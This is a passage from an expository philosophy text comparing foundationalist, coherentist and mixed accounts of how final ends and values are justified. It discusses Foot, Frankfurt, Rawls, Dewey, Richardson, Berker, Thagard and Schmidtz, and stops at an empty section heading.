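Elizabeth Anscombe connected needs with flourishing before Wiggins did. She observed that saying an organism needs a certain environment means that it won't flourish without it, not that you want it to have that environment. Whether the need affects how you act does depend on what you want. Philippa Foot developed the connection into a theory of goodness in *Natural Goodness* (2001).

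Foot starts with statements about how a kind of living thing lives, such as that oaks have deep roots or that wolves hunt in packs. These statements are not averages, so a description of how mayflies breed can be true even if most mayflies die before breeding. She then asks what each feature does for the organism's life. An oak is tall and heavy and would fall over without deep roots, so an oak with shallow roots is defective, whatever the gardener wants. If the blue patch on a blue tit's head does nothing for the bird, a blue tit without one is not defective.

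These norms cover more than what benefits the individual. A wolf that eats the kill without joining the hunt may do very well, but Foot still counts it as defective because wolves live by hunting together.

She thinks that we evaluate people in the same way, although what is good for humans includes far more than survival and reproduction, so choosing not to have children is not in itself a defect. But people depend on one another's help and can't always get it by force or affection, so they need to be able to rely on promises. Someone who breaks promises whenever it suits him therefore has a defect comparable to the wolf's.

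John McDowell raised a well-known difficulty for this kind of view by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf can now step back from its urge to hunt and ask why it should hunt when it could rest and eat what the others catch. It can accept that wolves need to hunt together and still ask what that has to do with its own choice. People already have reason, so a woman can likewise agree that human beings in general need to keep promises and still ask why she should keep this one.

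Foot replies that such doubts rest on a mistaken picture of practical reason. The doubter assumes that reasons come from a person's desires or interests, and then asks whether keeping promises meets that standard. Foot thinks there is no such prior standard. Seeing that a promise gives one a reason, and acting on it, is part of reasoning well as a human being. If the woman admits that she has most reason to keep her promise, but asks why she should do what she has most reason to do, she is asking for a reason when no more can be given.

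This is a good reply to someone who thinks that only self-interest can provide reasons, because that assumption needs a defence too. It is less effective against someone who accepts many kinds of reason and doubts only that the way her species lives is one of them. Foot's account of human life is more plausible because it includes much more than biology. But biology alone can't establish that choosing to be childless is acceptable and breaking promises is not, so her account, like Wiggins's, seems to rely on some prior judgments about what is good.

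### What a person cannot help caring about

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2004), Harry Frankfurt looks for the base in the individual's will. He distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. A man may want to flick a crumb off the table, but he wouldn't mind if the desire disappeared. If he cares about something, he also wants to go on wanting it, and he would think it a lapse to let the desire fade.

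On this view, a desire alone does not give a person even a weak reason to act. Frankfurt imagines that he has a sudden urge to kill his son, whom he loves. He thinks it would be preposterous to say that the urge gives him some reason to do it, which stronger reasons outweigh. Instead, the urge gives him the problem of whether to accept the desire as his own or reject it.

His main argument is another regress:

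1. Something is important only if it makes a difference.
2. Some differences are trivial, so it must make an important difference.
3. To know whether it is important, we must therefore already be able to tell whether that difference is important, which raises the same question again.

Frankfurt concludes that judgments of importance can rest only on what people care about. Something can still be important to people who don't know it exists. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks because the Greeks cared about their health. But a person who set aside everything he cared about, to work out from scratch what to care about, would have no basis for deciding. Before he can ask what he should care about, he has to know what he does care about, which is a question of fact.

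Frankfurt uses a similar argument in his book *The Reasons of Love*. Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, agrees that the inquiry has to start from existing cares, but points out that every inquiry starts somewhere. Scientists also begin with beliefs and standards they already hold, and sometimes end up rejecting them. A care can therefore come first in someone's thinking without being a foundation.

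The regress argument may show that a person must care about something before she can deliberate. A coherentist could accept this, because it doesn't require any particular care to survive the deliberation. The argument also doesn't show that the regress must end in caring. Audi could say that it ends in what an experience is like, and that agony makes an important difference whether or not anyone has a settled commitment to avoiding it. The regress argument alone doesn't establish Frankfurt's claim that nothing is important in itself.

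Frankfurt explains why some cares are more than starting points with a further idea, which he calls volitional necessity. A person is subject to it when she can't bring herself to will otherwise and fully accepts being this way. The central case is love, by which he means concern for the good of someone or something for its own sake. A father can't help loving his children, so he can't help treating their need for help as a reason to help them. Frankfurt thinks children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that this love doesn't usually come from noticing how valuable the children are.

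An addict's craving differs from love because he may submit to it against his will, whereas a wholehearted lover has no wish to be free of her love. In a 1984 essay, Frankfurt had allowed that a craving someone can't get rid of can create a need with moral weight, because the person suffers if it goes unmet. The two claims are compatible, since a doctor may have a reason to relieve an addict's craving even if the addict doesn't accept it as one of his own ends.

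Moran doubts that the passivity of love shows as much as Frankfurt thinks. Hardly anything is under our direct control, even getting to work in the morning. People can't choose their beliefs at will, yet they change them by reasoning about them. Likewise, a woman can say what she finds in her work or her family, and come to care more or less about them as she thinks it through, without simply choosing to.

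Love also matters to Frankfurt because it supplies final ends, and he thinks a busy life without them would bring no sense of achievement. In his 1992 essay "On the Usefulness of Final Ends", he pointed out that final ends are themselves useful because pursuing them gives us worthwhile things to do. Schmidtz builds on this in his account of how people choose ends. In *The Reasons of Love*, a review of Frankfurt's book, Quinn explains that love ties people to their final ends more firmly than an impulse or a choice could.

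### Survival and suffering

Most loves are personal, but Frankfurt thinks that practically everyone shares some, most clearly the love of living. Bernard Williams had argued that people's projects give them a reason to go on living. Frankfurt replies that this is true only of people who are seriously depressed and need a special push to carry on. The rest of us want projects because we expect to go on living and would rather not be bored. We love living, presumably because of natural selection, and we don't ask for a reason to continue unless that love has become very weak.

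A person can love life in this sense without enjoying it. A man in great misery may want to die, but Frankfurt says this shows only that he hates misery. If he could end the misery and go on living, he would. Frankfurt adds that people can't help caring about avoiding serious injury and illness, chronic suffering, unending boredom and complete isolation.

A sensible person can still accept any of these things for the sake of something else, but Frankfurt thinks we could not understand someone who wanted them for their own sake. Nobody could argue that person out of it, because he might make no mistake in logic and have no false beliefs. Frankfurt says that such a person's will is deformed rather than in error. Similarly, he accepts, as a point about logic, Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, but he thinks anyone who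 could seriously consider that choice would be crazy.

This part of the base seems secure, but it gives very little guidance. A soldier, a heavy smoker and a hermit can all agree that nobody should want death, illness or loneliness for its own sake, yet differ in how much they will risk or give up for other things. And if someone can love life and still want to die, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the claim that everyone loves life. More detailed guidance has to come from personal loves, which are less fixed.

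### How long the fixed part lasts

Frankfurt accepts that personal loves change. Nobody can change them at will, but they come and go within a single life. People can also correct them. A woman who loves both worldly success and peace of mind may discover that they conflict, and learn which she loves more by getting to know each of them better. She may find that something she loves is not what she thought, or that she misunderstood her own feelings. But Frankfurt thinks that once she knows all she can about herself and what she loves, there is nothing else for her to get right.

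He seems less sure about the universal part. He writes that the constraints against pursuing death or misery for their own sake "never change", but also that the human will could conceivably have been different. People think of morality as timeless, he says, because they suppose, "rightly or wrongly", that the most basic features of human nature can't change. The most consistent reading is that a person can't change these ends by deciding to. Whether anything else could change them is then a question about human beings that philosophy can't settle.

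Quinn thinks Frankfurt overstates the importance of unity and resolution. Augustine went through a crisis in which his will was deeply divided, and his later work was richer for it. People care about many things that conflict, and Quinn suggests that they may flourish best by managing the conflict and accepting some ambivalence. Wholeheartedness also doesn't guarantee goodness, since, as Quinn notes, Frankfurt admits that a person can love terrible things wholeheartedly.

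The lectures appeared in 2006 as Frankfurt's book *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, with comments by Christine Korsgaard, Michael Bratman and Meir Dan-Cohen. Bratman, best known for his work on plans and intentions, suggested that stable commitments could play the role that Frankfurt gives to necessity. Suppose a woman has decided to spend her Saturdays singing in a choir. She doesn't reconsider every week, because she has arranged other things around the choir and nothing has made her doubt the decision. The commitment guides her choices and gives her life some continuity, even though she could give it up.

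The lectures suggest a possible answer for Frankfurt. If someone asks the woman why she sticks to her commitment, she will mention other things she cares about, such as music or her friends. If she could give those up just as easily, her commitments would all be stable, but none would end the chain of justification. Volitional necessity explains why she might be unable to take the question seriously once it is about, say, her love for her children. It doesn't settle whether being unable to question an end gives her a reason to pursue it.

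But Bratman seems to be right about continuity. Frankfurt himself says that caring holds a person's life together over time because it involves a commitment to keeping a desire going, and a commitment can do that even if the person could abandon it. The personal loves he describes are also only relatively stable. So an agent who needs some fixed points to deliberate may not need any that she cannot give up.

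### Fixed in what way, and for whom

A severely depressed man might stop eating because he no longer cares whether he lives. For Wiggins, he needs food as much as anyone does, because he will come to harm without it whatever his attitude. Foot would add that he has lost something human beings need to live well. For Frankfurt, survival still gives him reasons to eat if he loves life and only hates his misery, but not if he has stopped loving life. Even then, he may have reasons to eat for the sake of someone he loves.

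Wiggins and Foot can therefore say that food is good for the man regardless of what he wants, but the claim may not motivate him at all. Frankfurt's base consists of ends the man actually has, so they can motivate him, but he can also lose them.

Wiggins, Foot and Frankfurt also differ on how long the base lasts. For Wiggins, a need belongs to a particular person in particular circumstances and lasts until she can realistically avoid harm without the thing she needs. A medical discovery could end the need for insulin, but people will need water as long as they have bodies like ours. Foot's norms apply to every member of a species, including those who don't conform, and would change only if the species came to live differently. The loves Frankfurt considers universal would last as long as human nature stays roughly as it is, but those particular to one person may end within a few years.

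## The view that values justify one another

Coherentists think it is a mistake to look for a base. The pleasures that Hume's man works to pay for also help to keep him well, and he would exercise less if he didn't enjoy it. On a coherentist view, he need not work out which of these ends is the ultimate one. Each is worth pursuing partly because it fits with the others, and he would have reason to reconsider any of them if it stopped fitting.

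Coherentists can agree with Frankfurt that a father may be unable to stop loving his children. But they deny that this inability gives his love priority in justifying his other values. They think his love supports some of those values and gets support from others, like everything else he cares about.

### Rebuilding the ship at sea

The best-known image of coherentism comes from *Protocol Sentences* (1932), by the Vienna Circle philosopher Otto Neurath. He compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it into dry dock to start again with the best materials. They can replace any plank, but not all of them at once, because they need the others to stay afloat.

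Neurath was arguing with Rudolf Carnap, who thought that direct reports of observation need no checking. Neurath imagined a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at the same time. With his left hand Kalon writes that he now sees only a table in the room, and with his right hand that he now sees only a bird. We can't keep both reports, and we may be unable to tell which to drop or whether to drop both. So we may have to give up even a first-hand report. When a new statement conflicts with what we already accept, we can either reject it or change what we accept to make room for it.

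The same choice arises with values. Suppose a woman who values loyalty learns that an old friend has been cheating elderly customers, and feels she ought to report him. She can dismiss the feeling or change her mind about what loyalty requires. Either way, she relies on other values, such as fairness, that she isn't questioning at the moment. On another day she might question her idea of fairness and rely on loyalty.

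The image fits Frankfurt's point that deliberation has to start from existing cares, since sailors who removed every plank would drown. It is less helpful for explaining what justifies the values a person ends up with, because a modest foundationalist also thinks that people revise their values piece by piece and might have to give up any of them. Coherentists add that the fit between values is what justifies them.

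### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

Nelson Goodman described how such repairs might work in logic. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he argued that we justify rules of inference by showing that they fit the inferences we accept, and justify particular inferences by showing that they follow the rules. If a rule permits an inference we can't accept, we change the rule. For example, "Whatever is true of every part is true of the whole" would let us infer that a lorry is light because each of its parts is light. But if an inference breaks a rule we are unwilling to change, we give up the inference. Goodman admitted that this was circular but considered the circle virtuous.

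John Rawls developed the idea for ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result reflective equilibrium. As Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts with her considered judgments, those she makes when she is calm and well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that would explain these judgments and extend to new cases. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she changes one or the other, and she continues until they agree.

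Rawls also wanted to exclude judgments that people make with hesitation. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence is no reason to exclude a judgment at the start, since weak judgments will probably drop out later. Knight adds the example of someone on the far right who is only faintly attracted to equality. Excluding his hesitant judgments would remove the ones that might have improved his view.

Suppose a woman is thinking about when lying is permissible. She starts with the judgments that she may lie to a violent man who asks where her friend is hiding, that a salesman may not lie about a car's brakes, and that a doctor may tell a dying man he will recover, to spare him distress. One principle that fits all three judgments is that lying is wrong unless it spares someone suffering.

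She then tries the principle on a new case. A financial adviser has lost a client's savings and tells the client they are safe, which spares her months of worry. The principle permits this lie, but the woman is sure it is wrong. She changes the principle so that lying is wrong unless the person being lied to would use the truth to harm someone. The new principle gives the right answers about the violent man, the salesman and the adviser, but it forbids the doctor's lie.

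She could add an exception for doctors, but she can't find a difference between the doctor and the adviser that would justify one, since both lies prevent someone from planning around the facts. She also realises that she had been thinking about the patient's distress and not about what he might want to do with his last few months. She concludes that the doctor should not lie either. She has changed both a principle and a judgment, without deciding in advance which to revise.

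If she considered only a few principles and kept nearly all her first judgments, she would reach what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide equilibrium, which he and Norman Daniels preferred, she would also consider rival principles and the arguments for and against them. Ideally she would consider all of them, though Rawls doubted that anyone could. Daniels stressed the role of background theories, which may be moral or factual. She might consult psychological research on whether dying patients want to know. She might also adopt a theory of why lying is wrong, such as that it takes away people's control over their own lives.

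A background theory adds support to a principle only if it rests on something other than the convictions that already support the principle. Knight gives a counterexample in which someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle of justice that says so. This person then offers two theories in support of the principle. One is that nobody should be badly off except through their own free choice, and the other is that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together the theories seem to support the principle, but the person's only reason for accepting the second is the original conviction, which is therefore counted twice.

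Daniels therefore required background theories to draw on judgments other than those that support the principle. The woman's theory about control passes this test if it also explains why surgeons need consent and why it is wrong to drug someone secretly, because those judgments aren't about lying. Without a requirement like this, a person could make her values look better supported just by restating them.

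Most philosophers regard reflective equilibrium as a coherentist method, because it leaves every judgment open to revision. Rawls called even firm convictions, such as the one against racial discrimination, "provisional fixed points". But Knight notes that some read the method as a modest foundationalism, since a judgment can influence the outcome simply because the person holds it, while a principle has no influence until her judgments favour it. The woman's certainty about the adviser was enough to overturn her first principle, but the method doesn't explain what gave that certainty its authority. Theories of initial credibility try to explain this.

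### Dewey and Richardson on ends

Two ends can't contradict each other the way two judgments can. They can only conflict in practice, as a wish to sleep late conflicts with a wish to see the sunrise. Coherence among ends must therefore be something other than consistency, and John Dewey thought that people discover it by looking at what they would have to give up to achieve their ends.

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey retold a story by Charles Lamb in which villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside it, and then burn down a house whenever they want pork. If eating pork were an end in itself, with a value that had nothing to do with how they got it, Dewey thought burning down houses for it would not be absurd. He concluded that people can't settle the value of an end before they look for means, because they learn something about whether the end is worth adopting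 when they find out what the means involve.

The obvious objection is that the pork tastes as good as ever, and the only problem is losing the house to get it. Dewey could accept this, because he distinguished between enjoying something and setting out to get it. The villagers may be right that pork is delicious, but their aim is a plan for changing their situation, and the plan includes the loss of the house. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he had already argued that once we have to choose between two goods, we no longer treat either as an end in itself. A man who eats well and rarely hears music will probably prefer a concert to a meal, while a starving man will prefer the meal. Dewey thought neither good is worth more apart from such circumstances.

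The question was also political. Dewey (1938), in *Means and Ends*, an essay on Leon Trotsky's defence of revolutionary morality, describes how Stalin's supporters abroad treated the socialist regime as a fixed end and excused the purges as necessary to preserve it. On Dewey's account, they should also have asked whether a regime that needed purges was still what they had wanted.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey thought that we test value judgments by acting on them and seeing whether the results are more satisfactory, without appealing to any fixed point outside human conduct. This is close to coherentism, because we count something as a loss only if we value it. The villagers who burn down a house to roast pork can count the house as a loss because they value shelter, and they could also reassess how much they value shelter. A foundationalist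 would say that such reassessments end in experiences like cold and hunger, which are bad whatever else people value. Dewey's argument doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that no end should be exempt from revision, which modest foundationalists already accept.

Dewey's villagers would probably give up pork or find a less wasteful way to cook it. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), the philosopher Henry Richardson describes another option, which is to keep an end but make it more specific. He had already argued in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), that a person should specify an end in whatever way best fits all his ends. The narrower end has to be a version of the original, so that anyone who achieves it also achieves the original.

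Suppose a nurse wants to be a good father and to do right by his patients, but his night shifts keep him away from home. He asks what being a good father involves, rather than which end matters more, and concludes that it means being there when his children need him, not every evening. By that standard he can work two nights a week, as long as someone the children trust is at home and he can swap shifts when one of them is ill. He also comes to think that doing right by his patients means turning down extra shifts that would leave him too tired to be careful.

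He could have removed the conflict more easily by deciding that a good father is one who pays the bills. But this would fit badly with the rest of what he cares about, including his reasons for wanting to be a good father. Those other ends prevent him from specifying an end however he likes. If they were weak, he could keep narrowing an inconvenient end until it required almost nothing of him.

The nurse wants to be a good father for its own sake. The specific end is what being a good father amounts to in his circumstances, rather than a means to it, just as Schmidtz's run was his exercise that morning. Richardson's account therefore explains how a person can reason about a final end without deriving it from a higher one. In the chapter *Practical coherence* (1994), he argues that our norms don't form a pyramid in which all support comes from a few principles. If some norms are credible by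 themselves, they are probably specific and scattered among the rest, and a person combines their support by connecting them. When a conclusion doesn't follow strictly from one norm, other norms can help support it.

Richardson (1994), in *Ultimate ends*, extends this to the end for whose sake a person pursues everything else. To critics who say that only philosophers think about such an end, he offers long fictional examples of people who are led to it by deliberating about what to do. His characters start with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments, and he recognises that this may look circular. A coherentist can reply that everyone must start with some commitments, but then the examples show only how people who already share the characters' commitments could develop them.

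### Why a web is not a circle

Coherentists also have to say what makes values fit together. In *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, Sayre-McCord (1985) calls a moral theory coherent if its principles never conflict, a path of justification connects each principle to all the others, and it answers every moral question that is legitimate by the theory's own standards. Traditional utilitarianism meets all three conditions, because one principle settles every conflict and justifies every rule. Ross's list of duties does not, because it leaves conflicts between duties to judgment.

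By this definition, the most coherent theory can be one in which everything depends on a single principle, which is a foundationalist structure. Sayre-McCord himself doubts that this kind of coherence is a virtue in theories people use to guide action. He expects our moral convictions to support conflicting principles, and argues that a working theory without conflicts is sure to be wrong. *Moral Coherence and Principle Pluralism* (2014) similarly objects that the usual idea of coherence favours few and simple principles from the start, and so is unfair to views like Ross's.

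Coherentism depends on beliefs supporting one another. In *Coherentism via Graphs*, Berker (2015) represents beliefs as dots and support as arrows between them, and points out that arrows can combine in two ways. Sometimes each of two considerations supports a third by itself. A man may have reason to cycle to work because it keeps him fit and also because it saves money, and if he lost one reason he would still have the other. At other times two considerations give support only together. For example, his promise to water a neighbour's plants and the principle that people should keep their promises jointly support his watering them.

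The man who works to earn, earns to eat and eats to work has three ends, each of which gets all its support from the next, so his work is ultimately worth doing only because it is worth doing. Berker agrees that a circle like this can't justify anything.

Suppose a woman values friendship, honesty and trust, and that any two of these support the third. Friendship and trust give her reason to be honest, because a friend who relies on her word would be hurt by a lie. Friendship and honesty give her reason to trust, because she can sensibly rely on a truthful friend. Honesty and trust make friendship worth having, because without them it would be little more than company. Some of this support is still circular, since honesty supports trust and trust supports honesty. But honesty supports trust only together with friendship, so no single circle provides all the support for any of her values,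 which is why coherentists prefer to speak of a web.

Berker also argues that simple circles prove too much. The argument assumes that if one claim supports another, the falsity of the second supports the falsity of the first. Every simple circle would then have a counterpart running the other way, so someone who judged that working, earning and eating were all worthless would have judgments that supported each other just as well. Joint support does not reverse in this way. If the woman decided that honesty was worthless, she could conclude that something was wrong with friendship or with trust, but she could not tell which.

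Joint support also lets coherentists use experience. The feel of cool water might support wanting to swim only together with other things a person accepts, such as that the lake is clean and that she isn't feverish. Those things need support too, so the chain of reasons doesn't stop at the feeling. Audi could reply that the other things she accepts merely remove doubts, as Ballantyne and Thurow said about checks on intuitions.

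However, joint support isn't enough for coherence. Berker considers a definition on which a belief is justified if it belongs to a set whose members all help to support one another, and shows that it fails. His example contains three beliefs:

1. I will live forever, and there are infinitely many primes.
2. There are infinitely many primes, and my son's favourite colour is red.
3. My son's favourite colour is red, and I will live forever.

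Any two of these claims entail the third, but believing all three could not justify anyone in expecting to live forever. Berker suspects that a better definition would have to count conflicts as well as support.

### Accepting the set with the greatest weight

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) defines coherence in terms of both fit and conflict. The definition uses a set of items, which can be propositions, goals or actions, and links between pairs of them. Positive links join items that fit together, such as an action and a goal it helps to achieve, and negative links join items that conflict. Each link has a weight that represents its strength.

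The task is to divide the items into those we accept and those we reject. We satisfy a positive link by accepting both items or rejecting both, and a negative link by accepting only one. A division's score is the total weight of the links it satisfies, and the most coherent division is the one with the highest score. It need not satisfy every link, since that may be impossible.

Suppose someone is considering whether to tell a lie that would prevent harm, and has four items to accept or reject. "Prevent harm" and "this lie is allowed" support each other, with weight 3. "Keep faith" and "never lie" support each other, with weight 2. "This lie is allowed" conflicts with "never lie", with weight 4. These are the scores for some of the sixteen possible divisions:

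| Accept | Reject | Score | Score if "prevent harm" has a weight of 1 of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| prevent harm, this lie is allowed | keep faith, never lie | 9 | 10 |
| keep faith, never lie | prevent harm, this lie is allowed | 9 | 9 |
| prevent harm, this lie is allowed, keep faith | never lie | 7 | 8 |
| prevent harm, keep faith, never lie | this lie is allowed | 6 | 7 |
| all four | none | 5 | 6 |
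| none | all four | 5 | 5 |

The first division satisfies the link of weight 3 because the person accepts both items, the link of weight 2 because she rejects both, and the link of weight 4 because she accepts one and rejects the other. Its score is 9. The second division swaps the accepted and rejected items, so it satisfies the same three links and also scores 9. The scores are equal even though the link between "prevent harm" and "this lie is allowed" is stronger than the one between "keep faith" and "never lie".

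Swapping the accepted and rejected items in any division can't change its score, because items that were together stay together and items that were apart stay apart. The tie would therefore remain even if we raised the weight of 3 to 300 or added a hundred more values with links between them. The links determine which items belong together, but not which group to accept. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, meets the same problem with six claims from a televised meeting about ending the war in Ukraine. The best division puts three claims on each side. He chooses between the sides by giving priority to the one claim he takes to be an established fact, which is about Russia's past conduct.

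Giving "prevent harm" its own weight of 1 breaks the tie in the same way. The person gains a point for accepting it, whatever else she accepts, and the first division wins by 10 to 9. The extra weight can be tiny because the two groups are otherwise equal.

Thagard and Verbeurgt accept that some items need an advantage of this kind. They call a problem "pure" if no item has such an advantage, "foundational" if we accept some items as justified by themselves, and "discriminating" if we favour some items but accept them only if they cohere well enough with the rest. They report that every coherence theory programmed so far is discriminating. In theories of scientific reasoning, for instance, the favoured items are the results of observation.

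This concedes to the foundationalist that at least one value has some support apart from its relations to other values. But that value can still be rejected. If "keep faith" had a weight of 2 of its own, the second division would win by 11 to 10, and the person would reject "prevent harm" despite its advantage. The other values also do not all depend on the favoured one, since most of the score still comes from the links.

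Independent weights also make the results more sensible. In the original example, the best division for a person who allows the lie rejects "keep faith", because rejecting it along with "never lie" satisfies the link between them. Few people would react like that to one permissible lie. If "prevent harm" and "keep faith" each had its own weight of 3, the best division would accept both along with the lie and reject only "never lie". It would score 13, while the original best divisions would each score 12. The person would keep both values and give up an overly strict rule, as someone seeking reflective equilibrium might.

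A coherentist might say that the extra weight just represents the support that "prevent harm" gets from values left out of the example. But if that support consists of more links, the tie returns once we include those values. She could also reject the scoring method. It handles only links between pairs, so it can't represent Berker's joint support or a conflict among three claims when any two of them are compatible, such as the three that generate the regress of justification. A different measure of coherence might not produce the tie, but its supporters would have to explain why it favours a set of values over its opposite.

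Even with the right weights, finding the most coherent set is hard. A hundred items can be divided into accepted and rejected in about 1.27 × 10³⁰ ways, and Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that, on a widely held assumption in computer science, no efficient method always finds the best division. They describe an efficient method guaranteed to reach at least 87.8 per cent of the highest possible score. Considering items one at a time is simpler, but the result then depends on the order. They suggest that people may often reason this way. Someone might therefore keep a value mainly because she considered it early, and have no practical way of finding out that another set would be more coherent.

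Deciding which items deserve extra weight is also harder in ethics than in science. Thagard and Verbeurgt favour observations because the world helps cause them, and they admit that it isn't obvious what could play that role for moral judgments, such as the judgment that people may eat some animals but not other people. They hope that moral views can gain some objectivity from the factual beliefs connected with them. But facts about who will be harmed do not by themselves give "prevent harm" its extra point. Audi would say that it deserves the point because of what pain is like, and Frankfurt would say that it does because people can't help caring about harm. A coherentist who accepts either answer is relying on something other than coherence.

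## Views that combine starting points with mutual support

Many philosophers think that a person's values support one another and that her reasoning about them had to start somewhere. They disagree about what the starting points contribute. Schmidtz treats a starting point as an end that begins her reasoning and may later gain support from the ends it led to. Others treat it as a judgment with some credibility of its own, which she may keep or drop depending on how well it fits with her other judgments.

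### Choosing an end and pursuing it

Schmidtz wants to use only the ordinary idea of choosing means to ends to show that people can choose final ends rationally. This sounds impossible, because an end that someone adopts to get something else seems to be merely a means.

Schmidtz gives the example of Kate, who as a teenager wants to do something with her life but has no idea what. She wants a career, so she chooses surgery, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. He calls her earlier goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, an end that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. The word refers to midwifery, a traditional comparison for how Socrates helped students bring out their own ideas. Finding someone to love is another maieutic end, which a person achieves by coming to love someone in particular.

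Schmidtz argues that a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it, so Kate need not pursue surgery in order to have a career just because she chose it for that reason. Similarly, he might have cultivated a love of writing because it would help him get a university job, and now write partly because he loves it. If he could write only for the sake of his career, he would lose all desire to write when he retired, which is hard to believe. Whether people's reasons change in this way is a psychological question that we can't settle by defining "final end".

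If Kate practised surgery only for prestige and stopped wanting prestige, she would have no reason to carry on. Her goal of settling on a career is different because she achieved it when she settled on surgery, and surgery can be worth pursuing without that goal. She may still value having a career, as someone values a safely parked car, but she doesn't need to pursue having one unless she is at risk of losing it.

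A more serious objection is that Kate may pursue both her work and her marriage as means to the broader goal of finding things to live for, which people never quite complete. Schmidtz asks what would happen if her husband died in an accident. If her devotion were only a means of having someone to live for, she should drop it and look for a replacement. She can't, because she has come to care about him in particular. Some people do marry mainly for company, so the example doesn't show that everyone's ends become independent, but Schmidtz needs to show only that this can happen.

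### Three models of how ends support one another

Nobody chooses all her ends, and most people just find that they want to survive and to be good at what they do. Schmidtz says that unchosen ends have "normative inertia", meaning that a person needs a reason to reject them but not to adopt them. They therefore give her a fairly stable basis for judging new ends. For example, Kate enjoys playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, and she realises that it will never satisfy her desire to be competent. Schmidtz accepts a version of Frankfurt's argument that deliberation has to start from existing cares, but he adds that people's choices gradually reshape some of what they start with, including their characters.

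His first model takes the need for something to live for as given. Settling on a career is one way to meet this need, and choosing surgery is one way to settle on a career. All of Kate's final ends except that initial need can then be rational choices. Beliefs can have a similar structure. In *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, Van Cleve uses "positism" for the view that chains of reasons can end in something unjustified that people simply posit.

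The second model explains the need for something to live for by its effect on survival. Having something to live for strengthens people's will to survive, so finding it serves an end that biology gives them. This leaves survival itself unexplained. Schmidtz thinks we can't take it as given, because the will to survive varies in strength and depends partly on what people choose to do. A person who has had to spend all her time staying alive may notice, once survival becomes easy, that she has nothing to survive for.

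In the third model, survival comes to serve the ends that it gave rise to. Schmidtz points out that people protect their desire to survive in a way that they don't protect most desires. If Ulysses expected the Sirens to take away his desire for broccoli, he would plan to eat something else. Because he expects them to take away his desire to survive, he binds himself to the mast. The desire to survive leads people to find things to live for, and these then give them reasons to survive. In Kate's case, the loop looks like this:

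1. Kate needs to stay alive in order to practise surgery.
2. She chose surgery in order to settle on a career.
3. She settled on a career in order to have something to live for.
4. Having something to live for strengthens her will to stay alive.

Schmidtz concludes that a starting point can be more like a launching pad than a foundation, because it serves its purpose by being left behind. Kate started out wanting only to survive, but now wants a life that includes her work and the people she loves. A desire for happiness or a dislike of boredom could also have started the process. Schmidtz claims only that people can acquire ends in this way, not that everyone does. He also admits that the argument doesn't work for someone with no desire to live, unless some other desire can play the same part.

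### What the loop justifies

According to Schmidtz, the circle is not vicious, because its links have empirical content. This distinguishes it from an argument that assumes its own conclusion. Psychologists could test whether having something to live for strengthens the will to survive, and if it doesn't, the circle is broken. But the man who works to earn, earns to eat and eats to work is also in a circle whose links are empirical and true, since food does enable him to work. Those links explain how he can keep going without giving him a reason to.

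Kate is better off than this man because she pursues surgery for its own sake. But the loop doesn't explain what makes surgery worth pursuing. Suppose she had devoted herself to a gang that robs pensioners. She would have had something to live for, her will to survive might have been just as strong, and she would have needed to stay alive to continue the robberies, so every link in the loop could have held. Schmidtz accepts a limit of this kind when he says he aims to show how final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se". The model shows that acquiring an end can serve other ends, but not whether the end is worth having.

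The loop also has a gap between choosing surgery and pursuing it. Kate's reason to stay alive is that she is pursuing surgery, but the rest of the loop supports only her choice of surgery, and Schmidtz insists that a reason for choosing an end need not be a reason for pursuing it. If we keep these reasons separate, we seem to have two chains instead of a circle. Her reasons for staying alive end in surgery, which she pursues for its own sake, and her reasons for having chosen surgery end in the bare desire to survive that she had as a teenager.

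Schmidtz could close the gap by extending his idea of inertia to chosen ends. Once Kate is a surgeon, she needs a reason to give up surgery but doesn't need a new reason to continue. This is plausible, and it would make her past rational choice a reason for what she does now. But it also means that Kate's ends can support one another only because each already counts for something just by being an end she has, so the loop would depend on something other than mutual support.

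Schmidtz says that a circle of ends takes time to complete, and that a person's ends can't all be justified at the start. When Kate chose a career in surgery, it had not yet given her any reason to survive. Years later, she has grown to love the work. This seems to give her better reasons to stay alive than she had then, but it would be strange if it also made her original choice more rational.

Schmidtz also argues that justifying every link justifies the whole chain. This is true if we are asking whether each of Kate's choices has a rationale. But we can also ask why she should have this set of ends rather than another. If she had become an astronaut, her ends might have formed an equally complete loop, and we couldn't tell from either loop which life was better.

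He thinks people should compare possible ends by asking how much each would give them to live for. This depends on whether the pursuit feels important to them, suits their talents, and is difficult without being overwhelming. Coaching a children's football team may give someone more to live for than trying to end world hunger, which matters more but may leave her feeling helpless. If chess has weakened a grandmaster's capacity to care about anything else, he may have less to live for than he could have had, even if he is fully satisfied with his life. If the comparison doesn't settle the matter, Kate should pick something and hope to grow into it, just as someone who can't decide between several cars eventually has to buy one.

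These are good questions for someone choosing a career. They can also count against some absorbing pursuits, such as a drug habit that makes a person less able to care about anything. But Schmidtz says that how much an end gives someone to live for is unavoidably subjective, so a talented and enthusiastic robber might have good answers to all of them. To criticise the robber's ends, we need judgments about what is worth pursuing, and those judgments also need support.

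### Credibility before coherence

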